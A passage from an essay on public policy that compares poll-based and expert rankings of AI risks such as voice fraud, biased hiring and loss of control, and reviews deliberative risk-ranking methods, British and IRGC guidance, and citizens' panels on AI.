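If all three are true, officials should follow the experts when the two groups disagree.

Few technocrats count only deaths as harm. Sunstein calls experts who do so "genuinely obtuse", and accepts that officials may give special attention to dangers that are hard to avoid, cause unusual suffering or mainly threaten children. To decide how much extra weight these dangers deserve, officials need to know what people value. Even a technocratic agency therefore needs some information from the public, though a concern ranking may be a poor way to get it.

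There is good evidence that people make factual mistakes about risk. When Slovic compared the beliefs of toxicologists and lay people, many lay people agreed that anyone exposed to a cancer-causing chemical is likely to get cancer, while toxicologists overwhelmingly disagreed. Many lay people also seemed to treat a substance as either safe or dangerous, whatever the dose. These errors can't be defended as differences in values. A voter who thinks about AI this way will see little difference between a one in fifty chance of disaster and a one in fifty thousand chance, although the difference should greatly affect how much to spend on preventing it.

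It is harder to show that mistakes explain the public's ranking of AI risks. The public and experts ranked the risks fairly similarly in both the Pew survey and the German one. Where the two groups disagreed, the researchers had no record of outcomes to show which group was wrong.

Whether experts make fewer mistakes than the public depends on the question. Rowe and Wright found little evidence in older studies that they do, but educated members of the public did much worse than specialists in the 2022 forecasting tournament. That supports following experts on AI fraud or progress in AI, which they can measure. Informed groups disagree so widely about the chance of an existential catastrophe that an official told to follow the experts would still have to decide which ones.

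Experts can also reinforce one another's errors. Sunstein describes group polarisation, in which like-minded people who discuss a subject end up with more extreme versions of their original views, and sees no reason to think experts are immune. Safety researchers who talk mostly to each other could become too worried, and engineers within a company could become too relaxed. The case for overriding the public is therefore fairly strong for harms with good records. For loss of control, experts are still the best source on how AI systems might escape their developers' control and what might prevent it, but their estimates of how likely this is deserve much less confidence.

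### Who can steer a ranking

Supporters and opponents of California's SB 1047 obtained opposite poll results within weeks by describing the bill differently. If priorities automatically followed polls, companies and campaigners would have a stronger motive to do this. Suppose a government divides $100 million for work on AI risks according to the share of people who name each risk as their main worry. A $2 million campaign that raises one risk's share from 10% to 15% would bring in another $5 million for work on that risk, even if the danger had not changed.

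Publicity is harder to control than wording. Sunstein observes that a vivid example is far more likely to arouse concern than statistics. Without saying anything false, a group with money can find one frightening case, pay to publicise it, and commission a poll while people still remember it. Sunstein accepts that such publicity is sometimes useful because it can draw attention to a neglected danger, but it can also lead to enormous spending on a small one.

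Companies can also lower concern without disputing any risk. In experiments by Slovic and colleagues, people judged something less risky after learning that it had large benefits, as the affect heuristic predicts. An AI company could therefore reduce fear of its products by advertising their use in medicine. This could change the ranking if the advertising lowered concern about some risks more than others.

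A government could prevent some manipulation by fixing the questions in advance, having critics check them and repeating them every year. It could also ask respondents again after they had heard the opposing case, to see which concerns remained. Poorly funded groups would still get less publicity than rich ones. Expert rankings can be manipulated too, since whoever chooses the panel can influence its conclusions. But outsiders can at least check the qualifications and interests of a few dozen named experts, whereas nobody can trace every advertisement or news story that influenced a poll.

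### People whom pollsters do not ask

National polls leave out foreigners. About 4% of the world's people live in the United States, so if an American company lost control of a dangerous AI system, most of the people at risk would have been excluded from American polls. They might have ranked the danger differently, since attitudes to AI vary greatly between countries. A world poll would include more of them, but many respondents would know little about AI, and there is no world government to act on the results.

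Following one group's concern can also move a danger to another group, as happened to farmworkers when more poisonous pesticides replaced DDT. Similarly, to make chatbots safer for their users, companies have paid workers in Kenya and elsewhere to read and label violent and sexual material. A poll of users would record the benefit of that work but not the distress of the people who do it.

Nobody can poll people who will live a century from now, yet they have a great deal at stake in any lasting effect of AI, such as a dictatorship that uses it to prevent all opposition. Human extinction is more complicated, because it would prevent future people from existing. Some philosophers think that would be an immense loss, while others doubt that failing to create people harms anyone. A concern ranking can't settle that dispute, because it measures only how much people alive today care about their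 descendants.

Expert assessment does not automatically represent any of these groups. The Delphi study covered only five years, and most of its panellists came from Europe or North America. Analysts can count harm to foreigners and future people, but only if they are told to. Wales has a commissioner who advises public bodies on the interests of future generations. A similar office could criticise both polls and expert reports for ignoring long-term harm, though its staff would have to guess what future people would want.

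### Concern that comes too late

People tend to prepare for disasters after they happen. Sunstein reports that people on flood plains are much less likely to buy insurance if there hasn't been a recent flood. Earthquake insurance sales rise sharply after an earthquake, then fall steadily as memories fade, even if the risk has not changed.

This pattern does harm in ordinary disasters, but communities can learn from one flood before the next. A severe enough AI catastrophe might leave no second chance. Suppose a legislature needs two years to pass a law on advanced AI, and companies and inspectors need another three to make it work. If people demand the law only after a serious incident, it won't be working until five years after that incident. AI systems can improve a great deal in that time, and the law would be too late for any catastrophe that came sooner.

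The public sometimes worries about risks in advance, as the 2026 polls on human survival show. But early concern can fade. In YouGov's polls, concern about extinction fell between early 2023 and late 2024, while AI systems kept improving. A government that adjusted its spending after each poll would have cut back during that period.

Experts may notice a danger before the public does, but that helps only if lawmakers act on their advice. The EPA's specialists took global warming seriously in 1987, when the public ranked it last, but the agency still spent little on it. Officials can prepare during calm periods by training inspectors and drafting laws, so that a warning incident leads to action within months. The need to fund this work before the public demands it is a reason not to tie all of an AI safety budget to current concern.

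### Two predictions about AI from the same psychology

Técnocrats and populists both cite psychology, but its findings support conflicting predictions about AI. The availability heuristic suggests that people will neglect dangers that have never happened, because they have no examples to recall. Research on dread suggests that uncontrollable dangers that could kill huge numbers at once will alarm people. Loss of control over AI fits both descriptions. The table applies some of the factors on Margolis's list to loss of control and to teenage suicides after conversations with chatbots. The entries are provisional judgements rather than survey results.

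| Condition that raises concern | Loss of control | Teenage suicides |
|---|---|---|
| Victims people can identify | No | Yes |
| Children specifically at risk | No | Yes |
| History of serious accidents | No, only minor incidents | Yes |
| Many deaths at once | Yes, in the worst cases | No |
| Threat to future generations | Yes | No |

Someone who expects the public to neglect loss of control can point to the first three rows, and someone who expects panic can point to the last two. Both could be right at different times. Perhaps people dread a danger only after they find it believable, and memorable examples help make it believable. Friedman's respondents worried far more about nuclear war than about AI, though neither had killed people in the previous year. Nuclear weapons had destroyed two cities and appeared in decades of films, while few Americans had seen anything that made an AI catastrophe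 seem real.

If this explanation is right, concern about loss of control should stay fairly low for years, then rise quickly after a vivid incident, and it could rise too far. Among the errors that researchers have linked to emotion, Kahan lists "probability neglect", in which people focus on how terrible an outcome would be and ignore how unlikely it is. A public that had paid too little attention to a 2% risk might then demand the same protection whether the risk was 2% or 0.002%.

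Researchers could test this hypothesis by asking the same people, before and after an incident, how believable and how dreadful they find each AI risk. Until someone does, psychology gives no general reason to assume that the public worries too much or too little about AI, because the same theory can explain both alarm and neglect.

### Whether fear is itself a harm

Fear can do damage even when the danger is small. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues tried to explain in *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988) why some risks that experts consider minor have large effects on society and the economy. The Three Mile Island accident, for example, reduced the use of reactors around the world and increased opposition to nuclear power. Fear of AI could likewise lead patients to refuse a useful diagnostic tool, or parents to lose sleep over job losses their children may never face.

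Anxiety is unpleasant, so a government that cares about its citizens' welfare should count it as a harm. Suppose 100 million adults would each pay $5 a year to be free of a particular worry about AI. Their relief would be worth $500 million a year, which would justify some spending to reduce the worry even if analysts thought the danger was negligible.

The calculation does not imply that the government should spend the money on reducing the danger, because an honest explanation might relieve most of the worry for a few million dollars, if people trusted whoever gave it. A false reassurance might be cheaper still, but Britain's experience with BSE is a strong warning against giving one. Even a true reassurance can fail, because people who already think something is dangerous may conclude that the speaker is dishonest. Margolis notes that reassuring reports from panels of scientists and doctors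 often have little effect on public fears, even though people generally trust both professions.

If officials spent more on the risks that frightened people most, they would also reward campaigners for making the public more anxious about a risk, and that anxiety would leave people worse off. Officials could limit this by giving fear a modest weight and checking whether it persists after people hear accurate information.

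On Kahan's account, fear can be a correct response to a threat against something a person values, and removing the fear but not the threat would make that person less able to protect it. For example, a parent who worries about a child's chatbot may check the conversations and discover a real problem. A ministry that calmed the parent without addressing the problem would make the child less safe.

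## Rankings by informed citizens using expert estimates

Christiansen and Hallsson proposed asking what people would want if they had the facts right. One way to find out is to give a group of citizens the best available estimates, let them discuss the risks, and then ask for a ranking. Vermont did this in 1990. In *A focus on risk*, Minard describes how a committee of 20 citizens spent a year studying the state's environmental problems with help from government staff. In an informal survey, Vermonters had worried most about contaminated drinking water and least about indoor air pollution and radon. The committee ranked indoor air pollution and radon among the state's highest risks and drinking water somewhere in the middle.

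Minard directed the project, so this isn't a neutral account, and the committee members were not the people who had answered the survey. Still, the ranking by a lay group that studied the evidence was much closer to the EPA specialists' ranking than to the survey's. The members changed the list of problems officials had drafted and held public forums to learn why people worried about each one, so they didn't simply adopt the officials' views. However, Vermont's budget matched the survey better than it matched the committee's ranking.

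### The Carnegie Mellon method

After the EPA's reports on comparing risks, the White House science office asked for a systematic method that federal agencies could share. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University designed one that takes each participant about a day, which matters because few people can spend a year on a committee. Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001) explain in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)* that earlier projects had described risks inconsistently and that nobody had checked whether the resulting rankings were reproducible. They tested their method on a fictional school, Centerville Middle School, with 22 health and safety risks, including lead poisoning, lightning and team sports.

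The organisers first define the risks. Fischhoff and Willis explain in *Adolescent Vulnerability* that the team grouped Centerville's risks by who could act on them, so school bus accidents were separate from car accidents on the way to school, which other authorities handle.

They then choose the attributes they will use to describe every risk. For Centerville, these included yearly deaths, four kinds of injury and illness, and the chance of death for the average student and for the student at highest risk. The team also drew on the psychometric studies to add attributes linked to dread and unknown risk, such as how many people could die in one episode, whether students or parents can control their exposure, and how well scientists understand the danger.

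Experts then write a summary sheet of a few pages on each risk, with low, best and high estimates for the numerical attributes. According to the sheet on school buses, half of Centerville's 430 students ride the bus, and a catastrophic accident is four to six times as likely as the national average because the buses use an expressway and cross a railway line. The sheets also cover what the school already does about each risk. The team tested drafts by asking readers to think aloud as they read, and had different people make the final decisions on the science and on the wording.

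Each participant studies the sheets and ranks the risks alone, before hearing anyone else's opinion. Participants also state how important each attribute is to them, and the organisers convert these answers into weights that add up to 1. They can then compute a score for each risk:

concern = *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w<sub>n</sub>x<sub>n</sub>*

Here each *x* is the risk's score on one attribute and each *w* is that attribute's weight. The formula gives each participant a second ranking. Suppose a participant ranks lightning first, but her weights put it 18th. She may have misread the sheet, or care about something her weights left out. The organisers ask her to think about the difference, and she can change either her ranking or her weights.

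The participants then meet in a small group with a facilitator and try to agree on a ranking, though nobody has to accept it. Afterward, each participant ranks the risks again in private. Throughout, the facilitator asks them to judge how much each risk matters and to ignore the cost of reducing it.

Fischhoff and Willis show how much the weights matter by comparing how four imaginary people would rank five of Centerville's risks. Person A cares only about deaths. B also cares about serious injury and illness, C adds less serious cases, and D also gives weight to qualities such as control and scientific understanding. In the table, 1 is the greatest concern.

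| Risk | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less common infectious diseases | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Self-inflicted injury | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Intentional injury by others | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Common infectious diseases | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Lead poisoning | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

All four used the same estimates, so every difference in their rankings comes from their values. Everyone ranked the less common diseases first or second, so the school's principal could act on those without deciding whose values are right. Common diseases ranked anywhere from second place to last place, so the principal would have to decide how much weight to give minor illness.

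### How well the method has worked

In *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)* (2001), Morgan, DeKay and colleagues tested the method with 218 risk managers, who ranked risks at the fictional school. In *Ecological Risk Ranking* (2004), Willis, DeKay and colleagues had 23 lay people rank ten hazards in a fictional Midwestern county, this time including damage to nature. In *Evaluating An Analytic-deliberative Risk-ranking Process in A Chinese Context* (2011), five groups of eight or nine Chinese participants ranked ten environmental hazards. In a 2012 study, 26 people in Pennsylvania and California ranked ten threats to American homeland security, from hurricanes to terrorist bombings.

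In the table below, agreement is the average correlation between pairs of participants' rankings, where 1 means everyone gave the same order. Satisfaction is participants' average rating, from 0 to 6, of how satisfied they were with their group's ranking.

| Participants | Agreement at the start | Agreement at the end | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 218 risk managers | 0.59 | 0.86 | 4.8 |
| 23 lay people, fictional county | 0.39 | 0.87 | – |
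| Chinese lay groups | 0.29 | 0.70 | at least 5.0 |
| Homeland security, three groups | 0.15 to 0.44 | 0.54 to 0.77 | 4.8 |

Agreement rose in every study. Willis and colleagues suggest that the sheets and discussions may have corrected misconceptions and helped people clarify their values. People may also have given way to the group. In all these studies, a participant's final private ranking was closer to the group's ranking than to their initial one. The homeland security participants said their groups had encouraged different opinions (5.2 out of 6), and they reported learning more from the discussion than from any other stage. But someone who defers to a confident neighbour may also feel they have learned something. A stronger test would be to give some people the sheets without any discussion and see whether their rankings converged as much.

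The researchers also compared the rankings people gave directly with those computed from the weights they gave each attribute. Morgan, DeKay and colleagues call the consistency between the two "reasonably high", which suggests that participants weren't ranking at random. Both consistency and agreement were lower for one set of high-variance risks, so the results depend partly on which risks are on the list. The managers often agreed on a ranking while disagreeing about which attributes mattered most. This can happen because a risk that scores high on nearly every attribute will rank near the top whatever the weights.

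In the homeland security study, people ranked pandemic flu, hurricanes and earthquakes highest, and anthrax and cyberattacks lowest. Friedman's survey respondents, by contrast, had ranked terrorism second of 100 risks for worry. All three groups in the homeland security study ranked pandemic flu first or second, but they disagreed about a terrorist nuclear explosion, ranking it first, third and sixth. Some participants thought it very unlikely because no terrorist had ever done it, while others thought that weapons always spread eventually. They couldn't settle the argument from the sheet because its estimates for that hazard had the widest range of all ten.

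*Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* (2019), a study by researchers at the RAND Corporation and elsewhere, compared deliberative rankings of homeland security risks with answers from RAND's nationally representative survey panel. The deliberative rankings were better informed and showed less evidence of bias, which is the most direct evidence that the method improves on a poll. However, the workshop participants had mostly answered online advertisements, so they may have differed from the national sample before they read the fact sheets. The study also counted rankings as better informed if they were closer to the facts on those sheets, which is an improvement only if the sheets are accurate.

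Officials have used or adapted the method a few times. *Prioritizing Environmental Risks to Health*, a chapter in a 2013 book on the United Arab Emirates, describes a ranking exercise that determined which eight kinds of environmental risk the researchers then studied. The US Department of Homeland Security needed to identify the cross-border threats that stood above the rest. *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* (Susel, Lasley and colleagues, 2016) points out that a rank order cannot show whether the top risk is slightly worse than the bottom one or a hundred times worse, so the department added a step that converted the order into relative sizes. A ranking of AI risks would need the same step before anyone used it to divide a budget.

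### Three AI risks, two sets of weights

Nobody appears to have published a ranking of AI risks by this method, but an example with invented numbers shows what such a ranking could add to a poll. In the example, experts score three risks from 0 to 10 on three attributes.

| Risk | Expected yearly loss | Worst plausible loss | Victims unable to protect themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice fraud | 9 | 2 | 4 |
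| Biased hiring | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| Loss of control | 4 | 10 | 7 |

Suppose the experts give the attributes weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Voice fraud then scores (0.6 × 9) + (0.3 × 2) + (0.1 × 4) = 6.4. Loss of control scores 6.1 and biased hiring 4.2, so voice fraud ranks first.

A group of citizens reads the same sheets and accepts every score, but cares much more about victims who could not protect themselves. Its weights are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. Loss of control now comes first with 6.7, followed by biased hiring with 6.2 and fraud with 5.1. The two groups disagree only about values, so the experts cannot say that the citizens have misunderstood the risks.

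Neither ranking shows where the next $1 million should go. The National Academies' *A Risk-Characterization Framework*, written for the US Food and Drug Administration, recommends that when some risks are easier to reduce than others, officials estimate each risk with and without the extra spending and rank the changes. Suppose experts estimate that an extra $1 million would lower the three risks' scores by these amounts:

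| Risk | Expected yearly loss | Worst plausible loss | Victims unable to protect themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice fraud | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Biased hiring | 0.10 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Loss of control | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

With the citizens' weights, $1 million spent on fraud lowers total concern by 0.23 points, compared with 0.18 for biased hiring and 0.06 for loss of control. This order reverses the citizens' ranking. With the experts' weights, the reductions are about 0.28, 0.09 and 0.07, so the order is the same. The two groups should therefore agree on spending the next million on fraud, even though they disagreed about which risk is worst.

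The result depends heavily on the estimates of what money can achieve. If the $1 million lowered the worst plausible loss from loss of control by a full point instead of a tenth of a point, that risk would rank first with either set of weights. So an official who is unsure whom to believe might learn more from a study of which safeguards work than from another survey of values.

### Official guidance that puts concern beside risk

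Some official procedures measure public concern without asking anybody to rank risks. HM Treasury's *Managing risks to the public* (2005), guidance from Britain's finance ministry, tells officials to commission an expert assessment of a risk and then assess public concern separately, before they consider what to do. The concern assessment uses six indicators, which *Setting Priorities among Risks* (Fischhoff, 2013) lists as familiarity, understanding, equity, dread, control and trust. Four of them resemble the dread and unknown-risk factors in the psychometric studies. The other two, equity and trust, cover whether people think the harm falls unfairly and whether they believe those in charge.

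Officials then look for options that address both the risk and the reasons for concern. For voice fraud, the expert assessment might show that most losses come from a few kinds of bank transfer, and the concern assessment might show that people are angry because banks refuse to refund victims. Officials could delay those transfers to reduce the risk and make refunds compulsory to address the unfairness. A poll showing only that 80% of people were worried about fraud would give them no reason to consider refunds.

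Officials then estimate the costs and benefits of each option in money where they can, and describe the rest in words. HM Treasury wants figures to aid judgement, not replace it, so it gives no formula for weighing a reduction in concern against a reduction in deaths. Officials can therefore give concern a great deal of weight or almost none. HM Treasury's companion document, *The principles of managing risks to the public*, at least commits the government to explaining how evidence informed its decisions, which few AI consultations have done.

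British regulators had recognised the need for such a tool earlier. Mansfield (2003), in *Gauging Societal Concerns*, notes that Britain's Health and Safety Executive had called for decisions to take account of societal concern, which raised the problem of how to measure it. The 2005 guidance was still listed on HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* page when the government updated the page in July 2025, though the listing does not show how often officials follow the guidance.

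The Swiss-based International Risk Governance Council (IRGC) published a similar framework in 2005. In it, officials and other interested groups first agree on what the problem is. Scientists then assess the risk, while social scientists carry out a "concern assessment" of how people see it and what social and economic effects it could have. Officials use both assessments to judge whether the risk is acceptable, tolerable if reduced, or intolerable before choosing measures.

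In the IRGC's framework, the number of people who should take part depends on the kind of disagreement. Officials can handle a well-understood risk with routine methods. If the science is very uncertain, they should bring in the groups that would bear the harm or the cost. If people disagree about values or about what the risk means, the wider public should join the debate. Voice fraud would mostly need routine methods, with some discussion of who should pay. Loss of control is both uncertain and disputed, so it would need the widest participation, although it is the hardest of these risks to explain.

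Both procedures keep estimates of harm separate from feelings about it, so officials can see when the two diverge. But they usually measure the concern of people who have not seen the expert assessment. If people are concerned because they overestimate the danger, officials still have to guess how much concern would remain once people knew the facts. The Carnegie Mellon method can measure that remaining concern, at least among the few dozen people who take part.

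### Citizens' panels on AI

Several panels have given members of the public time and information to think about AI. In 2019, two 18-person citizens' juries in Britain each spent five days considering whether AI systems should have to explain their decisions. After hearing from specialists, the jurors chose between more accurate systems and more explainable ones in four settings. They preferred accuracy for the two medical uses, diagnosing strokes and matching kidney donors with patients, but considered explanations at least as important as accuracy for hiring and criminal justice.

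Those choices suggest a problem with the weighted formula, which applies one set of weights to every risk. The jurors apparently gave an explanation more weight when an AI system rejected a job applicant than when it detected a stroke. Someone ranking AI risks might similarly care a lot about consent in surveillance but little about it in fraud prevention. Comparing the computed ranking with the direct one would help reveal such cases.

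In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll, in which people answer the same questions before and after they study and discuss a subject. The 1,545 participants, from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, read briefing materials, talked in small online groups and questioned experts. By the end, majorities in all four countries thought AI had had a positive impact, and opinion was generally a little more favourable than at the start. Most also accepted chatbots that behave like people, as long as users know they are talking to a machine. So learning about AI does not always make people more worried. But Meta sponsored the event, and its questions were about how chatbots should behave, a much narrower subject than the dangers of AI.

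Stanford ran another forum with several technology companies in late 2025, on AI agents that carry out tasks for their users. Participants in the United States and India were more comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks than handling medical or financial matters. They were more open to the riskier uses if an agent needed the user's approval before acting. A poll that measures worry about agents without mentioning safeguards would miss the effect of requiring approval.

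Other panels have produced recommendations instead of before-and-after figures. Eleven people in Britain followed the public debates around the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and their recommendations included an international body to govern AI. In early 2024, during Belgium's presidency of the EU's Council, 60 randomly selected residents met over three weekends to discuss the role AI should play in the EU. These panels suggest that ordinary people can form detailed views on AI policy in a few days, but they do not show how much the members' concerns changed or which risks they would have put first.

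None of these exercises gave people expert estimates and asked them to choose between fraud, job losses and loss of control. A government that wanted an informed ranking of AI risks would have to commission one.

### Who writes the summary sheets

The people who write the sheets can influence the ranking without stating anything false. Fischhoff argues that every risk measure, even a count of deaths, contains values that favour some interests. Suppose, with invented figures, that chatbots contribute to the suicides of 40 teenagers a year, each of whom would have lived another 65 years, and that errors by medical AI kill 200 elderly patients a year, each of whom would have lived another eight. The medical errors are five times as bad by number of deaths, but the suicides are worse by years of life lost, at 2,600 against 1,600. If the writers included only one of these figures, they would settle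 a moral question before the participants had discussed it.

Printing both figures would help, but a sheet with every possible measure would be unreadable, so somebody has to choose which to include. AI companies often have the best information about what their systems can do, but they also have an incentive to make those systems look safe. Safety researchers have the opposite incentive if a high ranking would bring them funding. A government could have critics from both sides check each sheet and let participants add missing risks and attributes, as Vermont's committee did with its list of problems.

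Good sheets are also expensive to produce. Morgan, Dekay and Fischbeck (2000), in *2000 Progress Report*, call writing them "very labor intensive". They had a two-year grant of $235,504 to complete the method and extend it to environmental risks. Researchers reviewed over 400 reports and publications for the ten homeland security hazards. AI sheets would also need frequent revision.

Adding more participants would cost little for a government deciding how to spend $100 million on AI safety. The homeland security study paid each person $100 for five or six hours. At that rate, 1,000 people would cost $100,000, plus facilitators' fees for more than 100 groups. A study of that size would greatly reduce the main weakness of the existing studies, which is that a few dozen volunteers cannot represent a country. Even in a large study, though, people who volunteer a day to discuss risk may differ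 from those who would never agree to take part.

Time can be a bigger problem than money. The National Academies' *Deliberation*, a chapter on how agencies should make decisions about risk, warns that broader discussion can help people who benefit from delay. A company facing a new safety rule could ask for a citizens' panel, then for better summary sheets, then for a larger panel, and sell its product in the meantime. Officials could prevent this by setting a deadline in advance and keeping temporary rules in force until the panel reports.

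Risks are hardest to summarise when expert estimates differ enormously. In the example above, loss of control scored 4 for expected yearly loss. If the experts could say only that the score was between 0 and 10, the risk's total with their weights could be anything from 3.7 to 9.7, so it could rank last or first. With the citizens' weights, the total would range from 5.5 to 8.5 and the risk would never fall below second place, because the citizens give expected loss half as much weight as the experts do.

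An honest sheet on loss of control would therefore give the low and high estimates, with the reasons for each, and would not present an average as the best guess. The facilitator could ask participants to rank the risks twice, first assuming that the sceptics are right and then that the worried experts are. If loss of control came near the top both times, officials could give it priority without waiting for the experts to agree. If it came first in one ranking and last in the other, the panel would have shown that the decision depends on a probability nobody knows, and officials would still have to decide how much to spend on precautions.
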